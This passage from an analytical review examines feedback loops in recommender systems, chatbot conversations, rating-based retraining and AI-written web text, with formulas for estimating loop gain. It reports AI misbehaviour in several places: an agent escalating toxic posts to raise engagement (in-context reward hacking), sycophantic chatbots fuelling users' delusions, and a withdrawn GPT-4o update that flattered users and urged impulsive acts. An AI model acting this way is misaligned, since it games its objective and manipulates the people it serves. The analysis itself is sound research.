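In this example, the formula gives a gain of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The formula works only if both tests examine the same change under similar conditions and the separated test runs until the loop settles. If the true gain is 0.8 and the test stops after five rounds, the separated effect is 3.36 instead of 5, and the formula gives 0.70. Separation must also not impair the algorithms' ability to learn, or the gap between the two results will partly reflect the loss of data.

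The formula also underestimates a loop that runs partly through each user's own history. Suppose a person's own viewing contributes 0.2 to the gain and shared data contributes 0.3. The personal part amplifies the difference in the pooled test to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so the formula gives 1 − 1.25/2 = 0.375 instead of the full gain of 0.5.

Separating the data doesn't capture every loop, because content creators also react. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a thumbnail redesign at the gaming platform Roblox. Tests before each of two launches found no significant effect, but analyses after the launches found improvements. One possible reason is that creators had changed their thumbnails to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do while few users saw it. Changes to the ranking algorithm also appeared more beneficial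 after launch than before. The paper gives no effect sizes, and a comparison over time can pick up unrelated changes, so these cases are suggestive at best.

### Field tests by country and by search query

Brennan and colleagues looked for symbiosis bias in a "25% country-diverted" test on a large recommender system, which assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other. The treatment promoted recently published content. The researchers calculated each country's exposure to treated countries from how much its users and theirs engaged with the same content.

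In control countries, engagement with recent content increased more where exposure was higher, as expected if the old algorithm had learned from treated users. In treated countries, the correlation was close to zero. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that internationally minded countries were turning to newer content anyway, since that trend should have appeared in both groups. But Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing countries before and during the test doesn't fully establish the cause. They also don't estimate how much larger the effect of a full launch would have been.

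Amazon produced more direct evidence by testing the same kind of change with two experimental designs. *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) examines a loop that holds back new products. Amazon's search ranking uses past behaviour, such as how often people click on a product after searching for a particular phrase. New products have no such record, so they rank low and get few chances to build one. The existing system estimated their click rate from other information. The treatment added a bonus for uncertainty, which shrank as data accumulated, so that new products were more likely to be shown.

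When users were split at random, a new product that did well among treated customers also rose in the control group's search results. When search phrases were split instead, "desk lamp" might always get the new method and "floor lamp" the old one, so most of what the system learned about desk lamps stayed in the treatment group. Raw comparisons are noisy because traffic varies greatly between phrases, so Musgrave and colleagues used each phrase's earlier outcomes to predict its outcomes during the test, then compared how far the two groups differed from their predictions.

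| Outcome | Users randomised (95% interval) | Queries randomised (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | −0.02% (−0.21 to 0.17) | +0.66% (0.28 to 1.03) |
| Purchases of new products | +0.48% (−0.24 to 1.21) | +2.21% (0.23 to 4.19) |

For all purchases, the gap is 0.68 percentage points. If the two tests were independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 1.10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For new products alone, the gap is 1.73 points, but its interval runs from about −0.4 to 3.8, so it could be due to chance.

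These numbers are good evidence that shared learning affects sales, but they don't measure the loop's gain. The formula above would give 1.03, suggesting a runaway loop, only because the pooled effect is about zero. Exploration helps through what the system learns, so there may be no immediate effect for the loop to amplify. Part of the gap may also have other causes. For example, a user-randomised test counts changes in a customer's later searches, which a query-randomised test largely misses.

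Pooling biases results towards zero when a better ranking helps people immediately and the control group then copies its successes. Musgrave and colleagues argue that pooling predictably has this effect, but the greedy algorithm is a counterexample.

### What remains after a push ends

Another way to study a loop is to intervene temporarily. After the intervention ends, a linear loop multiplies the remaining disturbance by g in each round. The short-video experiment with celebrities' bedtime messages lasted a week, and Luo and colleagues followed users for eight weeks afterwards.

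| Difference between treated and control users | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | Between +3.6% and +6.9% through week 8 |
| Total use | +2.1% | About +0.8% to +1.0% in weeks 1 to 6, then not clearly above zero |
| Games as a share of recommendations | +3.85% | +3.89% on average |
| Celebrity entertainment as a share of recommendations | +1.46% | +0.58% on average |

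The effect on late-night use fell from 13.8% to 3.6% over eight weeks, which corresponds to keeping about 85% of the effect each week. But at least half of it disappeared in the first week, probably because the messages' direct influence ended. After that, the effect shrank by no more than 9% a week on average, which would fit a weekly gain of about 0.91.

Habits could produce the same pattern without feedback. If people who start staying up late keep 80% of the extra use from one week to the next regardless of what the platform recommends, the loop accounts for only the remaining 0.11. The experiment had no group whose responses were kept from the recommender, so it can't separate habit from feedback.

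The gain per round is also unknown because Luo and colleagues don't report how often the platform updates its models. Keeping 91% each week means keeping 98.7% each day, so a loop with daily rounds would have a gain of 0.987 even without any habits. The platform also pools its training data, so the comparison leaves out anything that control users gained through the shared models. Luo and colleagues consider this spillover limited because only a tenth of users got the treatment, and they treat their estimates as lower bounds.

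The difference between the groups shrank over time, whereas a runaway loop would have made it grow. The part of the loop that runs through a user's own history therefore seems to have had a gain below 1, at least for a disturbance of this size.

To find out whether the recommender had changed, Luo and colleagues separately measured what the platform recommended and what share of those videos people watched. Across 38 categories, recommendations increased most for content that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign. People also watched a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category, but this increase was unrelated to how close the category was to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign did not simply work as an advertisement for celebrities.

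The feed data fit this account but could also fit others. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, and treated users spent more time watching at night. If night-time feeds contain more games, extra night use alone could have changed the mix. Oddly, games gained far more than celebrity entertainment in the following weeks. Luo and colleagues report the largest increases in celebrity recommendations among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

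### When interests run away

Field experiments last weeks or months, and nobody can observe a user's interests directly. Theoretical models can follow a loop for thousands of rounds, but they require assumptions about how interests change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item a by a number μ(a), which is large and positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. In each round the system recommends some items, the user clicks on some of them, and these responses change both the user's interests and the system's model.

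Interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from their starting point exceeds every limit at some time, even if they return in between. They are strongly degenerate if the distance tends to infinity. As formulas,

weak: lim sup ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = ∞

strong: lim ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖ = ∞

In the linear version, the interest in an item that the system shows in every round follows

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

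This is the recursion from the first section, with g = 1 + k and a constant push of b, so the interest diverges when k is positive. How often the recommender shows the item affects how fast this happens. With k = 0.1 and no constant push, showing the item in every round multiplies the interest by 6.7 over twenty rounds, while showing it in only every fifth round multiplies it by about 1.5.

Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that change partly at random. Weak degeneracy requires only some chance that an interest moves up when it is above a threshold and down when it is below. This definition is so broad that an interest that rose or fell by coin flip each round would meet it, even without any feedback. Strong degeneracy also requires that steps are bounded and that interests at extreme levels drift outwards on average, so it is better evidence of a self-reinforcing loop.

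In the simulations, a system usually chose five items from a pool of 100, and the user was more likely to click on items that interested them more. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a fixed step, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the other direction. The steps were random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01. Interest diverges under this rule only when the step is positive, although Jiang and colleagues write that it diverges for every item. With a negative step, a click lowers the user's interest, which pulls high interest back down.

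They found that an accurate recommender speeds up degeneracy. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the five items of highest interest drove those interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn from clicks. Choosing items at random was slowest. An artificial system that always showed the items known to change the user's interest in the largest steps was fastest.

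Exploration had a mixed effect. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed system's choices made interests degenerate faster, because the noise helped it find items with larger steps. Adding more noise slowed degeneracy. In large pools, purely random choice slowed degeneracy the most, followed by a learning algorithm that had to try every item it had never shown.

A larger fixed pool only delayed the problem for the learning algorithms, and it made the problem worse for the perfectly informed systems by offering them more items with large steps. A growing pool could stop it. The platform can prevent runaway by limiting how often it shows each item, but a fixed limit requires the pool to grow at least in proportion to the number of recommendations. In the simulations, a pool that grew with the square root of time was enough for random choice and largely enough for the algorithm that tried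 every new item. Thompson sampling, another learning algorithm, needed linear growth. The perfectly informed systems drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested, since nothing made them switch to new items.

### Varying how often people accept recommendations

More recent simulations start from real purchase and listening records. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of choices with eight different recommenders, each retrained monthly. A simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% unfamiliar ones. The simulations used adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

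The measure of diversity was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 as it concentrates on a few. On Amazon, total purchases became more concentrated as adoption rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee, the most popular item in one comparison, got 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed little.

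Individual consumption showed a different pattern. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly, and so had Amazon customers with some of the recommenders. But within each simulation, individual diversity fell steadily from month to month, whatever the adoption rate. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had used the same approach on Amazon data and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. The 2026 paper calls that increase illusory.

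That conclusion seems too strong. To find the effect of recommendations, one should compare users who accept them with users who don't at the same point in time. By that comparison, recommendations often increased individual diversity. The decline over time also occurred when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused all of it. A likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 80% of the options from popular items and the user's own past, and so creates a feedback loop even without a recommender.

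The measure may also exaggerate the decline. If the purchase counts are cumulative, as the definitions suggest, the Gini coefficient can rise while people's behaviour stays the same. Someone who makes 60% of their purchases from one category and 20% from each of two others has a coefficient of 0 after buying one item from each, and about 0.27 after 100 purchases. The individual coefficient also does not measure how many different items a person consumes. Barlacchi and colleagues note that the apparent gain in diversity with SpectralCF on Last.fm came from people dividing their listening differently among artists they already knew.

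### Which assumptions field data support

The simulated results depend heavily on the rules for user behaviour. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, interest runs away because of the assumption that clicks keep reinforcing it, with no boredom or other limit. The short-video experiment gives little support to this assumption, because the campaign's effect faded. But it doesn't refute the assumption, because each treated user got only one boosted message, while the model shows the same items indefinitely. A closer test would keep promoting a category to randomly chosen users for months and measure whether their interest keeps growing, including when they choose without recommendations.

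Field data, including the search-extension experiment, support the assumption that recommendations change what people choose. A fixed adoption rate is harder to defend, because in the short-video experiment the share of recommended videos that people watched rose in most categories. If better recommendations make people more willing to accept the next ones, the loop will be stronger than in a simulation with constant adoption, while a run of poor recommendations could weaken it.

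The choice of algorithm matters in experiments, as it did in the simulations. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two randomised studies of an online music store. In the second, collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers liked, reduced the overall diversity of sales. Random recommendations increased it, and several other methods had no effect. A gain measured with one recommender therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even on the same platform.

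The 40-40-20 rule for independent choices has the weakest support. Barlacchi and colleagues fixed these proportions in advance and cite earlier work in which a different model of user behaviour significantly changed the predicted diversity. A platform could replace the rule with data by giving a random group of users no personalised recommendations for several months and recording what they choose. Without such a group, it is hard to separate the recommender's contribution to any narrowing from that of people's own habits.

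The assumption that any number of people can use the same item suits streamed songs but not restaurants, which can fill up. Limited capacity restricts how far recommendations can concentrate visits at one restaurant. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) points out that the closest earlier simulation of recommendations in cities left out this limit.

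## Loops inside conversations and through user ratings

A chatbot rereads its last answer as soon as the user replies, whereas a recommender may take a day or longer to learn from what people watched. This conversation loop is a serving loop in which outputs return to the model through the transcript, web pages or files it reads next, and each turn is one round. Chatbots can also be part of a retraining loop, in which users rate answers as good or bad and the developer trains the next version on those ratings.

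### How a transcript feeds back

A tool-using agent adds each action and its result to the context it reads next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that after a failed action, this context contains the exact text of the action followed by an error message. Capable models can use the error to avoid the same mistake, but small models may repeat the failed action.

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described a riskier version, which they named in-context reward hacking. A model pursues a goal over several rounds, and harmful side effects grow as it adjusts to the results. In one example, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The models they tested are now several generations old.

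Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones, using 12 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model judged an item, such as whether some code was ready for use, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. In some histories 90% of the answers were "yes", and in others 90% were "no". On average, the history made the more common answer about five percentage points more likely. (The paper's formula counts conformity as positive but the reported average is negative, so the direction rests on Temkit's description of the results.)

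Raising the share of earlier "no" answers from 10% to 90% makes another "no" about 10 percentage points more likely. This gives a rough gain of 10/80, or about 0.13, which is far too low for a runaway loop. Five earlier turns had the same effect as fifty, so the share of "no" answers seems to matter more than their number. If so, changing one verdict in a history of ten would shift the probability of a "no" on the next item by about 1.3 points, and by less in a longer history. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was initially unsure.

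Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied how far models stray from their instructions over a conversation. In one test, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for an increasingly informal one. The researchers measured the divergence, D, between the model's word predictions and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

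D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

Moving D(t) to the right-hand side gives a gain of 1 + b. The fitted gain is −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. Divergence fluctuated around a fixed level instead of growing, and reminders of the goal usually lowered it.

But the fits are weak evidence about the gain. The test had eight turns, so each line appears to be fitted to about seven points. If D were a fixed level plus fresh noise in every turn, b would be −1 and the estimated gain zero, so noisy measurements can hide a real effect of one turn on the next. With reminders, the fit for Llama 3.1 8B gives a gain of −1.44, which would mean that D swings back and forth by growing amounts. Dongre and colleagues report no such growth, and the reminders changed D partway through the test.

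### Estimating the gain per turn

Changing one message and comparing what follows gives a better estimate, for the same reason that adding noise to live predictions does.

1. Pick a turn at random and save the conversation up to that point.
2. Write two versions of the chatbot's next message that differ in one measurable respect, such as how agreeable they are on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. Continue many copies of the conversation from each version.
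4. Score the later messages and average the difference between the two sets of copies at each turn.
5. Divide the difference at the next turn by the original difference.

Suppose the two versions score 8 and 4, and the chatbot's next messages average 6.1 and 4.9. The gain is (6.1 − 4.9)/(8 − 4) = 0.3. If scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 2, a standard error of 0.05 in the gain requires about 200 copies of each version. The result applies to one point in one conversation, so finding an average gain requires testing many conversations.

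If each message affected only the next, the difference would shrink to 0.36 after two turns. It may stay larger because the changed message is still in the transcript, where the model can read it again. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could wait one turn and then put the same version of the original message in some copies of the conversation. Any difference that remains between those copies must have passed through the messages in between.

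Copies of a conversation also diverge by chance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and sorted the endings into groups of similar texts. Pairs of undisturbed runs ended in different groups about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens of text (roughly 300 words) raised this to 67%, so the insertion accounts for only about 32 percentage points.

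How long a change lasts depends on how much of the conversation history the model receives. When the model received only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens pushed 36% of runs out of their original group and kept them out until the end. With the full history, the same insertion did so in about half of the runs. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain per turn depends on the memory settings as well as the model.

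Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment to the five steps above, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They had nine chatbots talk to simulated users with vulnerabilities such as mania or depression. In each selected conversation, they took the first chatbot message that an automated judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, wrote a calmer replacement, and continued the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's later messages scored about 0.4 points lower after the calmer message, and the difference did not shrink significantly over five turns.

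If the calmer message scored 3, the original difference was at least 4 points, so the gain over the first turn was at most about 0.1. A loop with that gain would have almost erased the difference by the third turn. In that case, the lasting effect probably came from the changed message, which stayed in the transcript, or from a new topic that the conversation kept to.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece. The researchers replaced one of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model generate its later answers again. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, 57.6% of these edits left the final score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

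Some of the improvement may be luck, because a conversation chosen because it went badly will often go better on a second attempt. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. They compared the edited runs with the original ones, not with unedited replays, which would have shown how much of the improvement was due to chance.

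Averages can also hide strong effects. Replacing all of a model's earlier answers raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised scores by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks.

Because the user's messages were fixed, these results leave out any effect that passes through the user. A chatbot's answer can affect its next one directly, through the transcript, or indirectly, by changing what the user writes. In a linear loop, the gain is the sum of these two effects, so the loop can be strong even if the direct effect is small.

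In a group of agents, one model's output also becomes input for the others. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) examines a committee of models that share a transcript. A small disturbance can change a single token, and later speakers may ignore the altered text, repair it, repeat it or base a preference on it. The paper doesn't estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

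### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Most of these experiments need simulated users because a person can't repeat the same conversation 200 times without remembering it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played airline and retail customers. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

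The simulators were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people, and it almost never wrote short messages. People were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to try another approach. Simulators also rated the conversations more favourably than people did.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that user simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluations, but *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulators with 1,000 real conversations across 16 kinds of use and found that they miss some behaviours specific to each kind.

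A simulator can be used to measure a gain only if its reply changes by the right amount when the chatbot's message changes. It can do this even if it is too polite on average, and writing convincing messages doesn't guarantee it. In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the realism of exchanges at an average of 4.15 out of 5, but this is weak evidence of how the simulated users would respond to a change. Simulators that go along with an agent's mistakes probably make those mistakes look more persistent than they would be with real customers, who object.

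A developer could check this by randomly giving real and simulated users one of two harmless versions of a message. If the choice of version changes real users' replies half as much as it changes simulated users' replies, the part of the gain that runs through the user is about half as large as in the simulation.

### A bias that passes between people and a model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that ran one round of a loop with real people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, then had 50 new participants judge each group before seeing the classifier's answer.

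| Who judged | Share judged "more sad" | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | 53.08% | 3.08 |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.33% | 15.33 |
| New participants before using the model | 49.9% | −0.1 |
| New participants while using it, on average | 56.3% | 6.3 |
| New participants in the last block of trials | 61.44% | 11.44 |

The model's bias was about 5 times that of the people it learned from. The new participants' bias rose by 6.4 points on average (42% of the model's bias) and by 11.5 points (75%) in the last block. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.1 for the average and about 3.7 for the last block.

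Either number would mean runaway feedback if it held in every round, but Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second model on the new answers. The estimate for the first link is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the first participants' bias runs from about 1 to 6 points, so the model could have multiplied that bias by anything from 2.6 to 15.

The first link also depends on how noisy the answers are. When the researchers trained the model on correct labels with a bias of 3 points, it showed the same bias. When they used random labels with that bias, it judged every group more sad, a bias of 50 points. A model that can't find a pattern does best by always choosing the more common label. The participants' answers were only 63% accurate, and a task that people find easier might show no amplification.

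Replacing the model with people removed most of the effect. A second group learned from the first group's answers and judged 54.8% of the faces more sad. New participants who saw the second group's answers went from judging 50.6% of the faces more sad to 51.45%, a change that could be due to chance. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model, but only 11% of disagreements with another person. The study doesn't show how long the bias lasts after people stop using the model.

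Real conversations with chatbots can be much longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to continue longer after either side expressed romantic interest. But the sample contains only people who reported harm, and the logs don't show what these users would have believed without the chatbot.

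*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests the mechanism by simulating 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. The simulated user updates beliefs rationally but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. As sycophancy increased, more users became confident in something false. Sycophancy also did more harm than false answers that didn't depend on the user's messages, so the loop itself contributed to the spirals in this model.

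### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy can also enter a model through user ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

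Tests before the launch missed the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and in A/B tests the users who tried the update seemed to like it. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to reveal that training has relied on them too heavily. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

The ratings' contribution is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part in combination with the others, and it does not report the ratings' separate effect. The evidence that people reward sycophancy is stronger. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust in a chatbot and their preference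 for it.

This preference alone doesn't create a gain. Suppose that ratings make every new version one point more agreeable than it would otherwise be, whatever the current version is like. The gain is then zero, and the models settle one point higher. If people reward flattery more as they get used to it, so that each extra point in the current version adds half a point to the next, the gain is 0.5 and the models settle two points higher. If they tire of it, the gain could be negative. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so there was hardly time for a second round that could have distinguished these cases.

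As with other retraining loops, a developer could measure this gain by giving two groups of users slightly different versions of the model, then training a separate successor on each group's ratings. Both successors would have to start from the same earlier model, because otherwise they could differ only because they inherited the difference between the two versions.

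## How much model-written text returns to the web and to training data

A chatbot's output gets back into training through the public web as well as through user ratings. Someone publishes text that a model wrote, a crawler copies the page into an archive, and a developer selects it for the next model's training data. The model-written share, q, which is the fraction of a body of text that models produced, can change at each step.

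Most measurements of q use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages and a major source of training text. Its crawler can't reach pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block it, so the archive leaves out private chats and much of social media.

### Stock and flow

A share can describe the stock, meaning all pages online at one time, or the flow, meaning the pages that people publish in a given period. Suppose the web has 100 pages, 10 of them model-written, and people add 20 more in a year, half of them model-written. The flow share is 50%, but the stock share is only 20/120, or about 17%. Over a year, the stock share changes by

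r·(f − q)

where r is the fraction of pages at the end of the year that are new, f is the flow share and q is the stock share at the start. In the example, this is (1/6) × (0.5 − 0.1), or about 7 percentage points.

Two recent studies measure how much of the text on the web is model-written. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls for the Pew Research Center. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls.

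Two other studies measure the flow of model-written text onto the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the longest paragraph in the oldest Internet Archive copy of each sampled page. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, tested 55,400 English articles with three commercial detectors.

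| Study | Pages counted | Stock or flow | Corrected for detector errors | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Stock | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | Flow since November 2022 | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Stock | Yes | 24% (33% of English-only pages) |
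| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Flow | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Flow | No, but measured error rates averaged under 2% | 50% |

Much of the spread arises because the studies measure different things. The Pew figure rises from 10% to 35% when it leaves out the decades of pages that are older than any chatbot. Graphite counts only articles and lists, not shops or home pages. It also requires most of an article to be AI-generated or AI-assisted, while the other three studies count pages with substantial AI editing. A looser definition gives a higher number. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which 74% of new pages "include AI content". Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that people also use AI to outline or rewrite their own articles, which makes any such count less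 clear.

The two 35% shares agree partly by accident. The Pew figure covers almost four years, including the first months after ChatGPT's release, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for mid-2025 alone. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in each Pew sample carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these pages aren't a random subset of the web. Dolezal and colleagues date pages by their first appearance in the archive, so some of their "new" pages may be older, which would lower the share they measure.

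The share of machine-generated text also differs between communities on the same site. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined nine million long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 and counted a comment as machine-generated only if a detector rated that at least 99% likely. The monthly share peaked at 8.5% in a forum for teenagers but never exceeded 1.3% in the politics forum.

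It is harder to explain why Graphite finds that the flow has been level at about 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth in the stock sped up. The stock's growth rose from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year since, and from 6.7 to 10.8 points for English-only pages. Working back from these rates gives an English stock share of about 3% in early 2023 and 16% in early 2025. The gap between Graphite's flow and this stock then averaged about 25 points in both periods, so by the formula above, growth should have stayed about the same unless pages were being replaced faster.

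Both findings could still be right. Businesses may have started using AI for product descriptions and home pages later than for articles. People may also have used AI to rewrite old pages, which the formula does not account for. A plateau in new articles is therefore weak evidence that the flow of all model-written text has stopped growing.

### How detector errors distort a share

A detector's sensitivity, Se, is the fraction of model-written pages that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the fraction of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone, so 1 − Sp is its false-positive rate. The flagged share, p, contains both correct flags and false alarms:

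p = Se·q + (1 − Sp)·(1 − q)

Solving for q gives the correction:

q = (p − (1 − Sp)) / (Se − (1 − Sp))

The numerator removes the flags that would appear if people had written every page. The denominator scales up the rest to allow for the pages the detector missed.

Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram, the detector used in both stock studies. They measured a false-positive rate of 4.5% on English-only pages and a sensitivity of about 72.5% on fully AI-generated English text. If the detector flags 20% of pages, the estimated share of AI-generated pages is q = (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 23%.

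| Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 14% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 30% | 38% |

With these error rates, the raw share of flagged pages is too high an estimate when few pages are model-written and too low when many are. It also understates growth by about a third, because it rises only 0.68 points for each extra percentage point of model-written pages.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranged from 0.66 to 1 across test collections. If 20% of pages are flagged, the corrected share is 25% at the lowest sensitivity and 16% at the highest. Estimates for other languages are much less certain, because the measured sensitivity was just 0.363 on text from models of about 2023.

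### Pages from before 2022 as controls

Test collections can also understate a detector's false-positive rate on web pages. Visokay and colleagues set their detector's English threshold to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them.

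The researchers therefore used 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 as controls. Language models wrote very little of the web then, so nearly every flag on those pages is a false positive. The pages come from the same archive as the later ones, so the researchers could estimate separate error rates by language, length, domain type and number of links.

A stronger commercial detector supported this assumption. It flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

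The controls can't show whether the error rates changed after 2021. If human writing starts to resemble AI writing, false positives will rise and look like growth in q. Visokay and colleagues allow each error rate to shift once after the control period and estimate 23.6% for August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). With no shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift continuously, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, and the data could not distinguish this version from the single shift. The 95% interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is how the error rates changed over time.

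The estimate also depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but it performed close to chance on real web pages. In the latest crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

### The disagreement about English pages

The two stock studies used the same detector on the same archive, but one reports 10% of English pages as model-written and the other 33%. Detector errors explain little of this gap. The detector flagged about 1% of the Pew pages from before ChatGPT, and correcting for that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 0.725 raises the 10% to only about 13%.

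The choice of pages explains more. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with little text, which leaves 58% of the captured pages. If none of the excluded pages contain AI text and the 58% also holds for English pages, their estimate becomes 0.33 × 0.58, or about 19% of all English pages.

The remaining disagreement, roughly 13% against 19%, is real but much smaller. The Pew researchers gave the detector each page's whole body text, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other surrounding material. Menus could dilute the signs of AI writing, but nobody seems to have tested both procedures on the same pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they left this material in. They write that this range brackets the Pew result, although that result, 10%, is below the range.

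Both studies find that the share is largest on .com domains, smallest on .edu and .gov, and growing overall.

### Growth on poorly linked sites

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites by PageRank, which gives a site a higher score when many well-linked sites link to it. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the highest-scoring sites were model-written, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-scoring sites. The highest-scoring group includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the lowest-scoring group includes sites for hair salons and dog-walking services.

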